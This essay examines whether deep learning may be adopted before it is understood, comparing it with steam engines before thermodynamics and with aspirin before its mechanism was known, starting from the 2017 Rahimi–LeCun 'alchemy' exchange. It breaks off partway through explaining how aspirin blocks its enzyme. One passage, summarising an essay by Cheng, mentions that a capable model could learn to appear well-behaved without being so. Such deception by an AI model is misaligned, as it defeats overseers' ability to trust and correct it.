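# Technologies that worked before anyone could explain them, and what they imply for machine learning

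## The argument that practice comes before theory

Several useful technologies worked before anyone could explain why. Steam engines pumped water out of mines for more than a century before physicists worked out thermodynamics, the theory of heat and work. Doctors gave aspirin for pain and ether for surgery without knowing what either did inside the body, and physicists and mathematicians have trusted calculations whose steps they could not justify. Some researchers cite this history to defend deep learning, which works well although nobody can fully explain why. Deep learning is machine learning with many-layered neural networks, whose numerical parameters are set by training on data rather than by a programmer. The researchers' argument, called here the argument from precedent, is that people were right to adopt useful technologies before they could explain them, so they may adopt unexplained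 machine learning methods too.

### The exchange of December 2017

One much-discussed statement of the argument came out of a quarrel at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference now called NeurIPS. Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, said in his speech accepting the 2017 "test of time" prize that machine learning had become "alchemy". NeurIPS lists the prize as going to a 2007 paper by Rahimi and Benjamin Recht on random features, a shortcut for a mathematically well-understood family of methods. Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* reports that he credited the alchemists with discoveries about metals, glass and medicines, but they had also believed that they could make gold. Live Science's *Google AI Expert* quotes him as writing that alchemy is fine for photo-sharing services, but he was bothered that systems that "govern healthcare and mediate our civic dialogue" now depended on it.

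Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who ran AI research at Facebook at the time, replied the next day in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He called the comparison insulting and wrong. Engineering artefacts, he wrote, "have almost always preceded the theoretical understanding", and one of his five examples was the steam engine, which came before thermodynamics. He argued that this happens because theorists are drawn to simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only when it has practical importance. He likened criticising the field for its lack of theory to criticising James Watt, who improved the steam engine, for not being Sadi Carnot, who later analysed the limits of such engines.

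LeCun thought the criticism was dangerous as well as unfair. He argued that the same attitude had led researchers to abandon neural networks for over ten years, despite ample evidence that they worked, because the networks lacked mathematical guarantees. He said people had preferred methods they could prove things about, and he pointedly included random features, the subject of the prize paper. He compared this to looking for your car keys under the street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else.

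Rahimi replied about six hours later, in a milder tone. His *Response to Yann LeCun* described the problem as one of teaching rather than a shortage of theory, and said that "Math for math's sake won't help." Experts such as LeCun had built up intuitions from many experiments, while newcomers saw only whole models that worked as if by magic. Rahimi asked for "simple experiments and simple theorems" that would let people pass those intuitions on, and he agreed that alchemical approaches speed the field up. A few days later, *An Addendum to Alchemy* (Rahimi and Recht, 2017) explained that by rigour they meant better experiments before more mathematics, of the kind a physicist runs to isolate one cause at a time. They were not asking anyone to invent more slowly, but they called "because it worked" a justification of last resort. LeCun accepted the point about teaching. According to Synced,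 he doubted that simple theorems specific to neural networks need exist, just as no general formula gives the motion of three bodies under gravity.

### What a guarantee would be

Following the dispute over guarantees requires some idea of what training does. A neural network is a mathematical function that chains together many simple steps, called layers. It turns one list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, into another, such as scores for "cat" and "dog". Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called parameters, adds up the results, and applies a simple nonlinear rule, such as replacing negative values with zero. Large language models have billions of parameters, too many for anyone to choose by hand.

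Training sets them. A loss function L(θ), where θ stands for all the parameters together, measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones on the training data. Starting from random values, the computer lowers the loss in small steps:

θ(next) = θ(now) − η ∇L(θ(now))

The gradient ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so gradient descent subtracts it from the parameters to reduce the loss. The learning rate η sets the size of each step. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers can record every parameter and every gradient during training. The difficulty, on their account, is complexity, because the combined effect of these known parts is very hard to work out.

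Whether going downhill reaches the lowest point depends on the shape of the loss. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph. A bowl is the usual picture. On a convex loss there are no poor valleys to get stuck in, and under mild conditions mathematicians can prove that gradient descent with small enough steps approaches the lowest possible value. The loss of a neural network is in general not convex. A toy case with a single parameter w is enough to show what then goes wrong:

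L(w) = (w² − 1)² + 0.3w + 0.4

This curve has two valleys. Gradient descent that starts at w = 2 and takes small steps stops at about w = 0.96, where the loss is 0.69, because every small move from there leads uphill. The better valley, at about w = −1.04 with a loss of 0.09, lies behind a hill that it never crosses. Nobody can draw the landscape for a model with billions of parameters, and no general theorem guarantees that training will end in the best valley or even a good one. Rahimi and Recht gave real examples in which adding up numbers in a different order led gradient descent to a very different point.

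A second guarantee, called a generalization bound, is a proof that a model's performance on new examples from the same source will not fall too far below its performance on the training examples. Classical theory gives useful bounds for simple models with few parameters. Neural networks often have more parameters than training examples, and Simon and colleagues write that these networks find good solutions and handle new data better than classical theory can guarantee or explain.

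LeCun was right that the missing guarantee was not evidence that the networks failed, and the later success of deep learning supports him. His account of why researchers dropped neural networks is less reliable, because he was a participant with a grievance and his own later summary is more mixed. In posts from July 2021, he mocked reviewers of the late 1990s for rejecting methods with non-convex losses and no generalization bounds, but he also portrayed them as complaining that the code took more than twenty minutes to run (LeCun, 2021). Slow computers may have been a large part of the reason researchers dropped the networks.

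Rahimi and Recht observed that practitioners adjust the design of a network until gradient descent can fit it, and that, as a result, an optimiser that lowers the training error faster can produce a network that does worse on new data. Gradient descent therefore works so well partly because people keep the designs that suit it.

### The argument in four steps

LeCun never set out the argument from precedent as a formal argument. Written out, it runs:

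1. People often adopted useful technologies before anyone could explain them.
2. They were right to do so at the time.
3. Deep learning resembles those technologies in the respects that made adopting them right.
4. So people may adopt deep learning now, before anyone can explain it.

The first premise is a matter of historical record, though a list of famous successes can't show how "often" it holds, because it leaves out the unexplained technologies that turned out useless or harmful. The second is easy to misjudge because we know the outcomes. Recovering after swallowing an untested powder doesn't show that swallowing it was right. Whether adopters were right depends on their evidence of effect at the time (observations or trials showing that the thing worked, whatever the reason), how much harm a failure would do, and what the alternatives were.

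The argument depends mostly on its third premise. To assess it, we first have to say which features of the earlier cases made adoption right. Being unexplained cannot be one of them, since plenty of quack remedies were unexplained too. Suppose steam engines were a reasonable choice because a stalled pump was easy to notice and a mechanic could fix it. Then a defender of deep learning has to show that its failures are also easy to notice and fix, and it is irrelevant that steam engines came before thermodynamics.

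### Studying what works and relying on it

"Adopt" in the conclusion can mean two things. In the research version of the argument, scientists should study and develop methods that work, and funders should pay for this, whether or not a theory explains them. In the deployment version, other people may rely on those methods, as when a hospital acts on a network's diagnosis or a bank on its credit score. The two versions need different evidence. A handful of good precedents gives some support to the research version, because a few large successes in research can make up for many failures. But a patient can be harmed by a single failure, and to judge that risk he needs to know how often such systems fail, which a list of successes doesn't show.

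LeCun argued for the research version. The harm he described was that researchers had abandoned a promising line of work, and he advised Rahimi to build the missing theory. He mentioned workshops he had organised to bring theorists and deep learning researchers together. His reply did not address whether a hospital should trust a network. He made his position clearer in a February 2019 seminar talk at the Institute for Advanced Study, which the Institute titled *The Epistemology of Deep Learning*. The abstract describes trial and error as a legitimate but inefficient method of investigation and gives the field the task of finding "the equivalent of thermodynamics for learning and intelligence". It also includes a warning that general theories have limited practical implications, so he did not expect theory to replace the work of engineers.

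Others have used the steam engine in the same way. Simon and colleagues cite it as a reason to expect theory to follow practice, and to work on that theory. Quanta Magazine's *The Uselessness of Useful Knowledge* (2021) retells LeCun's case sympathetically, but celebrates the laws of thermodynamics rather than the engines. It ends by recalling that alchemy promised far more than it delivered, and warns against misplaced confidence in algorithms. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight*, a post on the blog Windows on Theory, accepts LeCun's point about the street light when the aim is practical, but replies that someone who wants to understand the terrain does well to start where the light is good.

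Rahimi's speech, however, was partly about deployment. His examples were health care and elections, and an answer about how science progresses does not address them. In his reply, he talked about newcomers to the field and did not press the point about deployment. The two men ended up closer on how to do research, but they stopped discussing whether to rely on technology that no one can explain.

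Explicit arguments for the deployment version are harder to find. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (Cheng, 2026) comes close. Cheng argues that the essence of engineering is to start using something effectively before fully understanding it; Watt did not wait for thermodynamics, and humanity has "always used first and understood later". The essay shows that people still make the argument, but gives it only weak support. Its central proof treats a full explanation of a language model as a set of human-readable rules, equivalent to an expert system (a program of hand-written if–then rules). But thermodynamics explains steam engines without being such a set of rules. Cheng also does not conclude that reliance is safe. The essay includes a warning that a capable model could learn to appear well-behaved without being so, and that nobody could see the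 difference from the inside.

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, a leading AI developer, goes further in that direction in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), calling it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how very capable and autonomous systems work. His company still sells such systems. Firms and their customers seem to act on the deployment version of the argument, though it seems people seldom defend it in print.

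### What "unexplained" can mean

People say that nobody understands a technology when quite different things are missing. At least five situations go under that description:

- No theory. Researchers at Google's DeepMind laboratory found that language models did better on problems when the prompt included "take a deep breath", and it was unclear to them, VentureBeat reported, exactly why.
- A wrong theory. Batch normalization, a step that rescales the numbers passing between a network's layers, came with an explanation that later work suggests was off the mark; Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt showed in *ACM Queue* that other researchers had repeated it as fact.
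- A partial theory, which explains some features and leaves others unexplained. Theorists can work out how certain training settings should change as a network grows, but not what the network will learn.
- An empirical rule without a mechanism, that is, a regularity fitted to observations with no account of the parts and processes behind it. The strength of many inhaled anaesthetics follows closely from how well they dissolve in oil, and that regularity does not reveal how they cause unconsciousness.
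- A calculation without a justification. In the late 1940s physicists subtracted infinite quantities from one another and got predictions that matched experiment, with no good reason to think the subtraction legitimate.

The differences matter most when people use a rule or design outside the conditions in which they have seen it work. Someone with an empirical rule can predict well within those conditions but can't tell where the rule will stop working. A partial theory may or may not cover the feature on which safety depends. A wrong theory can be worse than none if it makes people confident enough to skip tests they would otherwise have run. A precedent from one of these situations is therefore poor evidence about a technology in another, and deep learning is in several of them at once.

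### Gilbert's objection

Thomas Krendl Gilbert, a machine ethicist, denies that the famous precedents lacked the relevant kind of explanation. In 2023 he also called AI alchemy, but meant it more literally than Rahimi had. He said the builders think that what they are doing is magical. LeCun responded by posting a link to his talk on deep learning as an engineering science in the tradition of the telescope and the steam engine. Gilbert told VentureBeat that the comparison fails because earlier engineering "was built atop natural science, so its underlying mechanisms were well understood." He gave the example of a dam, which an engineer can design for a stream or a river because theory captures the basic dynamics at any size. Large language models, he said, are "bigger than we know how to scientifically investigate".

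Amodei makes a similar claim in passing when he calls the present lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology", but he offers no historical comparison. If he is right, no past technology fits the first premise of the argument from precedent, or at least none fits closely enough to be useful.

Gilbert claims that engineers knew the mechanisms of their machines, and that this knowledge let them change the size of a design without nasty surprises. The first claim could be true even if the second is false. LeCun and Gilbert disagree about the telescope, which LeCun lists among the inventions that came before their theory and Gilbert uses as an example of theory that holds at any size. Settling the dispute requires knowing what the builders and users of each technology knew when they adopted it, and whether that knowledge covered the next, larger machine or the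 next patient. Both sides rely on the steam engine as an example, and its records are good enough to check.

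## Steam engines before thermodynamics

The history of the steam engine supports LeCun on one point and Gilbert on another. Engine builders from 1712 onwards knew why the piston moved, because natural philosophers had worked out air pressure in the previous century. But for more than a hundred years after 1712, they did not know what heat was or how much work they could get from a given amount of it.

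### One stroke of Newcomen's engine

Thomas Newcomen, an ironmonger from Dartmouth, set his first well-documented engine to work near Birmingham in 1712. A large beam rocked on a pivot like a see-saw. From one end hung a piston, which fitted into an upright cylinder above a boiler, and from the other hung the rods of a pump at the bottom of a mine. One stroke went like this:

1. The weight of the pump rods pulled their end of the beam down and the piston up, while steam at barely more than atmospheric pressure filled the cylinder below the piston.
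2. A valve shut off the steam, and a jet of cold water sprayed into the cylinder.
3. The steam condensed into a little water, which left a partial vacuum.
4. The atmosphere, pressing on the open top of the piston, drove it down, and the other end of the beam lifted the pump rods and the water.
5. Fresh steam drove out the spent water and air, and the piston rose again.

The steam served only to clear the air from under the piston, and the atmosphere pushed the piston down. Eugene Ferguson's *The Origins of the Steam Engine* gives enough figures to check the engine's power. The piston was 21 inches across, with an area of about 346 square inches. The pressure difference was about half an atmosphere, or 7.3 pounds per square inch, so the air pushed with a force of about 2,500 pounds. Over a six-foot stroke, fourteen times a minute, that comes to about 210,000 foot-pounds a minute, or a little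 over six horsepower.

Ferguson objects to the saying that science owes more to the steam engine than the engine owes to science, because anyone who knew the pressure of the air in 1712 could have calculated the force on the piston of Newcomen's engine. Galileo, Torricelli and Pascal established that the atmosphere exerts pressure. Otto von Guericke, Christiaan Huygens and Denis Papin then looked for ways to make it do work. Huygens sketched a cylinder in which exploding gunpowder drove out the air. In 1690 Papin published a design that boiled a little water inside the cylinder and let the steam condense, so that the atmosphere pushed the piston down. Ferguson calls this sequence of ideas an indispensable prerequisite of Newcomen's engine. Newcomen's essential improvement was to spray cold water inside the cylinder instead of cooling it from outside, which raised the rate from three or four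 strokes a minute to twelve or more.

Ferguson has to assume that Newcomen knew of Papin's work, since no record shows where he got his ideas. Two contemporaries who wrote about the engine credited chance and Providence. One of them, the Swedish engineer Marten Triewald, reported that Newcomen discovered the internal spray when cooling water accidentally leaked into the cylinder and the piston smashed through the bottom. Crawford (2018), in a blog post on science and the early inventors, repeats a story that the physicist Robert Hooke advised Newcomen by letter, but this is hard to reconcile with Ferguson's account of how sparse the records are. It is safer to say that the engine depended on scientific ideas in circulation than to say that it depended on what Newcomen had read.

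Knowing about air pressure let builders calculate how wide a cylinder they needed, but not how to proportion the rest of a bigger engine. The pressure was fixed, so power in principle grew with the area of the piston, and a cylinder about 40 per cent wider gave twice the power. In 1721 Henry Beighton published a table of the cylinder and pump sizes needed for a given depth and quantity of water. But a wider cylinder also needed different boilers, valves and pipes, and *The Making of Steam Power Technology* (Nuvolari, 2004) describes builders working out those proportions by slow trial and error. Triewald, who had put up several engines in the north-east of England, went home and in 1728 built one with a 36-inch cylinder, a size that was within the range of Beighton's table but had almost no precedent. It broke down constantly because its parts were badly proportioned, and its owners dismantled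 it in 1734. The failure is a counterexample to Gilbert's claim that theory lets engineers change the scale of a design safely.

Most engines ran for years with little maintenance. Local craftsmen could build them, and the boilers were not very dangerous because they worked at such low pressure. Even without a theory of heat, a mine owner could see that the pump was worth having, because his workings would flood without it.

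### Duty, and Watt's condenser

What Newcomen's engine did badly was save coal. To compare engines on this, engineers came to use a measure called duty:

duty = (pounds of water raised × feet raised) ÷ bushels of coal burned

An engine's duty was the number of pounds of water it could raise by one foot on a bushel of coal. John Smeaton, the leading engineer of the 1760s, surveyed fifteen engines around Newcastle in 1769. William Pole's *A treatise on the cornish pumping engine* (1844) converts his measurements to an average duty of 5.59 million, with a range from 3.22 million to 7.44 million. Smeaton then built a test engine at his house and varied one part at a time. The engine he built in 1772 reached 9.45 million through better proportions and workmanship, without any new idea about heat.

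James Watt, an instrument maker at the University of Glasgow, found the main source of the waste while repairing a model of Newcomen's engine. Every stroke heated the cylinder with steam and then cooled it with water, so the next charge of steam lost much of its heat rewarming the metal. When he tried using less cold water, the cylinder stayed warmer and some of the water turned to steam, which spoiled the vacuum. This happened because water boils at a lower temperature under lower pressure. The cylinder therefore had to be hot to save coal but cold to give full power. In 1765 Watt realized that he could keep the cylinder hot and condense the steam in a second vessel, connected by a pipe and kept cold. He also closed the top of the cylinder and used steam instead of air to push the piston down.

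Watt knew more about heat than Newcomen could have. He had measured that condensing steam could heat about six times its own weight of well water to boiling point, but he could not understand why until the chemist Joseph Black explained latent heat to him. Latent heat is the heat that water absorbs as it turns to steam, without getting any hotter, and gives back as it condenses. Crawford says this understanding led directly to the condenser. That may be too strong, since the conflict between hot and cold was visible in the model, but Watt did learn from Black why so little steam could carry so much heat. His partial theory explained where the heat was being wasted, but not how heat produced work.

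Duty became important because mines using Watt's engine paid his firm according to the coal it saved. Both sides therefore needed an agreed figure for the old engines, and a trial of two of them in Cornwall in 1778 set it at about seven million. Seventeen Watt engines in Cornwall averaged 19.6 million in a 1793 count, though Pole notes that no authenticated report confirms this. A survey of 23 engines in 1798, taken during a dispute over their performance, gave only 15.8 million after leaving out two doubtful results.

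Watt thought a perfect engine would use one cylinderful of steam at atmospheric pressure for each stroke and condense it in a perfect vacuum. By one nineteenth-century account, he inspected the best engine in Cornwall, a machine at the Herland mine with a reported duty of 27 million, and declared that no further improvement could be expected. Within forty years the best Cornish engines had reached three times that duty.

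### High-pressure steam in Cornwall

They did it by a method that Watt had suggested himself and then avoided at the pressures where it paid. His 1769 patent included the idea of shutting off the steam early in the stroke and letting the steam already in the cylinder expand and push the piston the rest of the way. A rough calculation shows the attraction. Suppose that the pressure of the steam falls in proportion as its volume grows, and ignore the pressure on the other side of the piston. A cylinder of volume V, filled with steam at pressure p for the whole stroke, does work pV. If the valve closes a quarter of the way along, the work is

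(pV/4) × (1 + ln 4) ≈ 0.6 pV

The engine does 60 per cent of the work with 25 per cent of the steam, or about 2.4 times as much work per pound of steam.

Letting steam expand in the cylinder gained little in practice near atmospheric pressure. Steam that started at 15 pounds per square inch and expanded fourfold ended below 4, which left hardly any push to overcome friction and the imperfect vacuum. Steam that started at 55 still had about 14 at the end of the stroke. Expansion was therefore worthwhile only with high-pressure steam, which Watt strongly opposed using. After his patent expired in 1800, Cornish engineers, whose mines had to bring in coal by sea from Wales, were free to try it.

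Richard Trevithick was the most important of these engineers. Before building his first high-pressure engines, which released their used steam into the open air, he asked a mathematician friend, Davies Giddy, how much power he would lose without a condenser. Giddy replied that the loss would be one atmosphere of pressure, whatever the pressure in the boiler. Those engines were small and cheap, but burned about a quarter more coal than Watt's. In 1812 Trevithick built the first engine of what became the Cornish type. It was essentially Watt's pumping engine, with its condenser, supplied with high-pressure steam from a new kind of boiler. Cornish engineers commonly ran these engines at about 40 pounds per square inch and could close the steam valve after as little as a tenth of the stroke.

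Engineers could calculate with pressures, as Giddy did, but they still thought that the pressure of steam drove the engine and that heat was needed only to make the steam. They often compared the engine to a water wheel, with pressure corresponding to the height of the fall. A small stream falling a long way can do as much work as a large stream falling a short way, so by that comparison a little steam at high pressure should do no better than a lot of steam at low pressure. Cornish engineers kept using high-pressure steam because it lowered their coal bills.

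### What the duty figures mean

Turning duty into thermal efficiency, the share of the coal's heat that ends up as useful work, takes three numbers. A bushel of the Welsh coal burned in Cornwall weighed about 94 pounds, according to Pole. Good Welsh steam coal gives about 14,000 British thermal units (Btu) a pound, which is a modern round figure assumed here. And one Btu, the heat that warms a pound of water by one degree Fahrenheit, is equivalent to 778 foot-pounds of work. The heat in a bushel is then

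94 × 14,000 × 778 ≈ 1,024 million foot-pounds

An engine with a duty of 19.6 million converted 1.9 per cent of that heat (19.6 ÷ 1,024) into the work of lifting water. The first two rows of the table allow for Smeaton's lighter bushel of Newcastle coal, which weighed 84 pounds.

| Engines | Duty (millions) | Thermal efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomen engines near Newcastle, average, 1769 | 5.59 | 0.6% |
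| Smeaton's improved Newcomen engine, 1772 | 9.45 | 1.0% |
| Watt engines in Cornwall, average, 1793 | 19.6 | 1.9% |
| Reported Cornish engines, average, 1812 | 19.3 | 1.9% |
| Reported Cornish engines, average, 1838 | 48.7 | 4.8% |
| Best reported Cornish engine, 1835 | 91.7 | 9.0% |

The percentages depend on how much heat the coal contains. Nuvolari quotes a rule of thumb from the economic historian Nick von Tunzelmann that makes them about one and a half times as high, or nearly 14 per cent for the best engine. The rule implies coal with only about two-thirds of the heat per bushel assumed here. Both sets of figures cover the boiler, engine and pump together.

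Nobody could have filled in the last column before the 1840s. The figure of 778 comes from the kind of experiment James Joule performed in that decade, in which he used falling weights to turn a paddle in water and measured how much the water warmed. Until then, engineers could rank engines by duty but not say how far any was from the best possible.

### Pooled measurement

The Cornish averages come from *Lean's Engine Reporter*, a monthly publication that a group of mine owners sponsored from 1811. They hired Joel Lean, a respected mine engineer, to compile it, and his family continued it after his death. For each engine, Lean reported the cylinder size, the load on the piston, the length and number of strokes, the coal burned and the duty. A counter in a locked box recorded the strokes so that nobody could inflate the figures by miscounting.

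Engineers could use the reports to judge whether a change was worth making. Shortly before 1827, Samuel Grose introduced a system of wrapping the cylinder and pipes to keep the heat in, which he did not patent. The best yearly average rose from 45 million in 1826 to 77 million in 1828. As other engineers followed, the average for all reported engines rose from 30.5 million to 41.7 million by 1829. The reports could also show that an idea was not worth its cost. Arthur Woolf, Trevithick's main rival, expanded the steam in two cylinders, one after the other. In 1825 a mine installed a new engine of this kind and a new single-cylinder engine, and both reached about 42 million. Woolf's engine cost more to build and maintain, and he went back to single cylinders himself.

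Nuvolari, in *Data for engineering design*, explains why competitors shared this information. Investors usually held shares in several mines, so they gained when engines improved across the district. Engineers worked from one job to the next, and a good figure in the *Reporter* advertised their skill. Cornwall's share of British steam patents fell from 9.4 per cent before 1813 to 0.9 per cent afterwards. He connects the sharing with Walter Vincenti's account of engineers who collect data systematically where they have no adequate theory.

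The reports' share of the improvement is harder to determine, because they began just as high-pressure engines arrived and the averages cover only the engines that owners put forward for inspection. The best sign that measurement itself mattered may be an old engine by Watt's firm at the Stray Park mine. Its duty was 16 million when Lean first reported on it in 1811, and after three years of reports it was averaging 32 million.

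### Palmer's objection

Outside Cornwall, many engineers did not believe the figures. In 1829 a correspondent in *The Spectator* predicted that the figures would lead people to ask why engines elsewhere did not do as well. Some people answered that the Cornish engines did not perform as well as reported. In 1838 G. H. Palmer argued in the *Transactions* of the Institution of Civil Engineers that the reported duties went beyond "the limits Nature has assigned steam to perform". He calculated that no steam engine could exceed a duty of 44 million.

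Palmer relied on the caloric theory, then the leading account of heat, which treats heat as an invisible, weightless fluid that can move between bodies but cannot be created or destroyed. The theory explained why things expand when heated, among other things, and steam engines seemed to confirm it. George Lee, a mill owner near Manchester, measured the heat entering one of Watt's engines from the boiler and the heat reaching the condenser, and found them nearly equal. Some of the heat had in fact turned into work, but the engine was only about 2.5 per cent efficient, so the difference was too small for his methods to detect.

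Palmer said that the evidence would have to be strong to outweigh a law of nature. That rule is sensible if the law is well established, but Palmer trusted his own law enough to set aside a great deal of evidence. The average of all the reported engines had been above his maximum since 1832, and the best engines reached twice that maximum. Sceptics had raised reasonable doubts about how Lean's staff accounted for coal and leakage, but Pole lists special trials to check the reports as early as 1815 and describes a Cornish engine put up outside the county. Robert Armstrong, who defended Lancashire practice, still called the figures "gross exaggerations" in 1839.

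Low-pressure engines remained the usual choice in the rest of Britain until the late 1840s. The disbelief was only part of the reason. Manufacturers also feared high pressure, and the jerky stroke of a Cornish engine suited a mine pump much better than a spinning machine. Still, a wrong theory let engineers justify ignoring a method that would have saved them coal.

### What Carnot, Clausius and Kelvin added

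Sadi Carnot also believed in the caloric theory, but he reached a different conclusion from Palmer. In an 1824 book that almost nobody read at the time, he used the theory to explain why high-pressure engines were better. He argued that an engine's efficiency depended on how far the heat fell in temperature between the boiler and the condenser. High-pressure steam is hotter, so its heat can fall further, and letting the steam expand cools it before it reaches the condenser.

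Carnot imagined an ideal engine that could also run in reverse, using work to carry heat from the cold side back to the hot side. If another engine got more work out of the same heat between the same two temperatures, part of that work could drive Carnot's engine backwards and return all the heat to the boiler, with work left over. Carnot considered this perpetual motion, which he took to be impossible, so he concluded that no engine could get more work from the heat than the ideal one.

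Joule's experiments undermined this proof, because they showed that work and heat convert into each other. The work left over might simply be heat taken from the cold side. Rudolf Clausius in 1850, and William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, soon afterwards, saved Carnot's conclusion by changing what it rested on. Heat turns into work, they accepted, but no engine can run just by drawing heat from its coldest surroundings. The limit then takes the form

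maximum efficiency = 1 − Tc/Th

where Th and Tc are the temperatures of the hot and cold sides on the absolute scale that Kelvin proposed in 1848. For a Watt engine with steam at 100°C (373 K) and a condenser at 40°C (313 K), the maximum is 16 per cent. Steam at 40 pounds per square inch above the atmosphere is at about 142°C (415 K), which raises it to 25 per cent. The best Cornish engine reached 9 per cent, a little over a third of what was possible. The ceiling that Palmer should have calculated was around 250 million.

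By then the Cornish engineers had done most of what the theory recommended. Duty rose most quickly between 1811 and about 1846, then levelled off before Clausius published. The theory was more useful to marine engineers. In the early 1850s John Elder, an associate of the Glasgow engineering professor William Rankine, brought back the two-cylinder engine for ships. Steam that expands a long way in one cylinder cools the walls, and the next charge condenses on them. Splitting the expansion between two cylinders reduces that loss, but saves fuel only at pressures above about 60 or 70 pounds per square inch, higher than Cornish engineers used. Woolf had worked below the pressure his two-cylinder design needed to save fuel, and nobody then could have told him so. Rankine set out the new theory for practising engineers in a manual of 1859. Nuvolari finds that they still had to combine its general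 advice with rules of thumb, because nobody could calculate how steam and cylinder walls exchanged heat.

### Boiler explosions

Watt had worried that exploding boilers would turn the public against steam. He may also have had a commercial motive, since a high-pressure engine could do without the condenser he had patented. High-pressure boilers did prove dangerous. Trevithick's had a large tube running through it to hold the fire, and at around 50 pounds per square inch, not far above the normal working pressure, the tube tended to collapse, sometimes with an explosion. Woolf's cast-iron boilers cracked. The *Reporter* ranked engines by duty, which measured how efficiently they used coal, so an engine with a dangerous boiler could still head the list.

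In the United States, the worst of these accidents happened on river steamboats, and engineers disagreed about the cause. Some thought that water touching red-hot plates broke down into hydrogen, which then exploded. Others thought that water splashing onto overheated metal turned to steam faster than any valve could release it, and still others blamed weak iron or ordinary excess pressure. In the 1830s a federally funded committee of the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia tested these theories by experiment. It found no support for the hydrogen theory and showed that a gradual build-up of pressure could burst a boiler violently. Operators could therefore prevent many explosions with sound plates, working valves and enough water, without a correct theory of heat.

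Laws and standards came slowly. Congress did not pass an effective Steamboat Act until 1852, when it required boiler tests and licensed engineers on passenger steamers. In England, the engineer William Fairbairn gave evidence after a boiler explosion at Stockport in 1851 and called for an association to keep registers of boilers, like the Cornish registers of engines. Manchester got one in 1855, but Nuvolari reports that only a small proportion of steam users joined. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers did not produce its first general code for building boilers until 1914, more than sixty years after Clausius's paper. By then engineers had long understood how heat becomes work, but the code dealt with matters such as the strength of plates and riveted joints.

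## Aspirin: knowing that a drug works and knowing how

From 1899, when the German firm Bayer began to sell aspirin, until 1971, doctors knew that the drug relieved pain, fever and inflammation, but not what it did inside the body. They understood less about how it worked than Newcomen's successors did about the steam engine, since those engineers at least knew what pushed the piston.

### From willow bark to Bayer

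Edward Stone, a clergyman in Oxfordshire, happened to taste willow bark in about 1757 and found it very bitter. It reminded him of Peruvian bark, an expensive imported remedy for agues, the recurring fevers that were often malaria. Stone told the Royal Society in *An Account of the Success of the Bark of the Willow* (1763) that he was also impressed by the maxim that remedies grow near the causes of diseases, since willows and agues were both common on wet ground. He dried a pound of bark beside a baker's oven, powdered it, and gave it to about fifty people over five years. He said that it failed only in a few stubborn cases, which he then cured by adding one part in five of Peruvian bark.

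Stone's theory was wrong. Peruvian bark contains quinine, which kills malaria parasites, while willow contains salicylates, chemical relatives of aspirin that lower a fever but do not kill the parasites. His evidence that willow bark worked was also weak. He took care not to bleed or purge his patients, so that he could credit any change to the bark, but he had no untreated patients for comparison, and recurring fevers often stop by themselves. The doses also look small. *From plant extract to molecular panacea* (Wood, 2015) puts the salicylate content of such bark at around 2 per cent. Stone's usual dose of a dram, about 3.9 grams, would then have held less than 80 milligrams, roughly a quarter of the amount of drug in an ordinary aspirin tablet.

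Better evidence came in the 1870s, when the Scottish doctor Thomas Maclagan used salicin, a purified willow compound, against rheumatic fever. By then chemists could make the related salicylic acid on an industrial scale, but it upset the stomach. In 1897 Felix Hoffmann, a chemist at Bayer, attached an acetyl group (two carbon atoms, three hydrogens and an oxygen) to salicylic acid, producing a pure and stable form of acetylsalicylic acid, or aspirin. His superior Arthur Eichengrün later claimed to have directed the work, and Wood reports that the historian Walter Sneader supports him. Bayer's head of pharmacology, Heinrich Dreser, was reluctant to pursue the drug because people thought salicylic acid weakened the heart. Bayer had added the acetyl group to make the drug easier to take, and nobody there knew that it was also the part that protects against heart attacks.

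### Vane's experiment

Before 1971, pharmacologists had found that aspirin and similar drugs interfered with many enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions in the body, and had at some point used each of these effects to explain how the drugs worked. Vane and Botting (2003), in *The mechanism of action of aspirin*, give three reasons why these theories failed. The effects usually needed more of the drug than patients have in their blood. The drugs that blocked a given enzyme most strongly were not the ones that reduced inflammation most. And nobody could explain why blocking that enzyme should relieve pain, fever and swelling all at once.

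John Vane, a pharmacologist in London, came to study aspirin's action through his work on allergic reactions. In the late 1960s he and Priscilla Piper passed fluid through the lungs of sensitised guinea pigs and then over strips of living tissue, which contracted when the lungs released active substances. These included prostaglandins, which nearly all cells can make and which act as local chemical signals. Aspirin reduced the amount of prostaglandin released. While writing a review, Vane realised that the lungs released far more prostaglandin than they had initially contained. They must have been making it during the experiment, so aspirin might be stopping them from making it.

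Vane tested the idea on the Monday. He ground up guinea pig lungs, removed the debris, and divided the liquid among test tubes with arachidonic acid, the fatty acid from which cells make prostaglandins. Aspirin reduced the amount of prostaglandin formed, and more aspirin reduced it further. Indomethacin, a stronger drug of the same family, also reduced it. A steroid, an antihistamine and morphine had little or no effect, which suggested that the reduction was particular to aspirin-like drugs. In his Nobel lecture, quoted in The Rheumatologist, Vane said he was convinced by the end of the day.

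The new theory passed the tests that the older ones had failed. Researchers already had evidence that prostaglandins could cause fever and inflammation, and within a year they showed that ordinary doses gave patients enough of the drug to block prostaglandin production. Two papers in *Nature* alongside Vane's extended the result beyond guinea pigs. In one, J. B. Smith and A. L. Willis gave three colleagues 600 milligrams of aspirin and found that it strongly inhibited prostaglandin production in their platelets, the small blood cells that start a clot.

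### How aspirin blocks the enzyme

Biochemists filled in the rest over the next twenty-five years. In outline, it works like this:

1. An injury or other stimulus causes a cell to release arachidonic acid from its membranes.
2. The acid enters a narrow channel in an enzyme called cyclooxygenase, or COX.
3. The enzyme adds oxygen and bends the acid into a ring. A second site on the same enzyme then converts the product into a compound called prostaglandin H2.
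4. Other enzymes turn this compound into different signals. Some promote pain and fever and others protect the stomach lining. Platelets make thromboxane, which promotes clotting, and the walls of blood vessels make prostacyclin, which opposes it.
5. Aspirin enters the channel and passes its acetyl group to one particular building block of the enzyme, called serine 530. The acetyl group stays there, so arachidonic acid can no longer get past.

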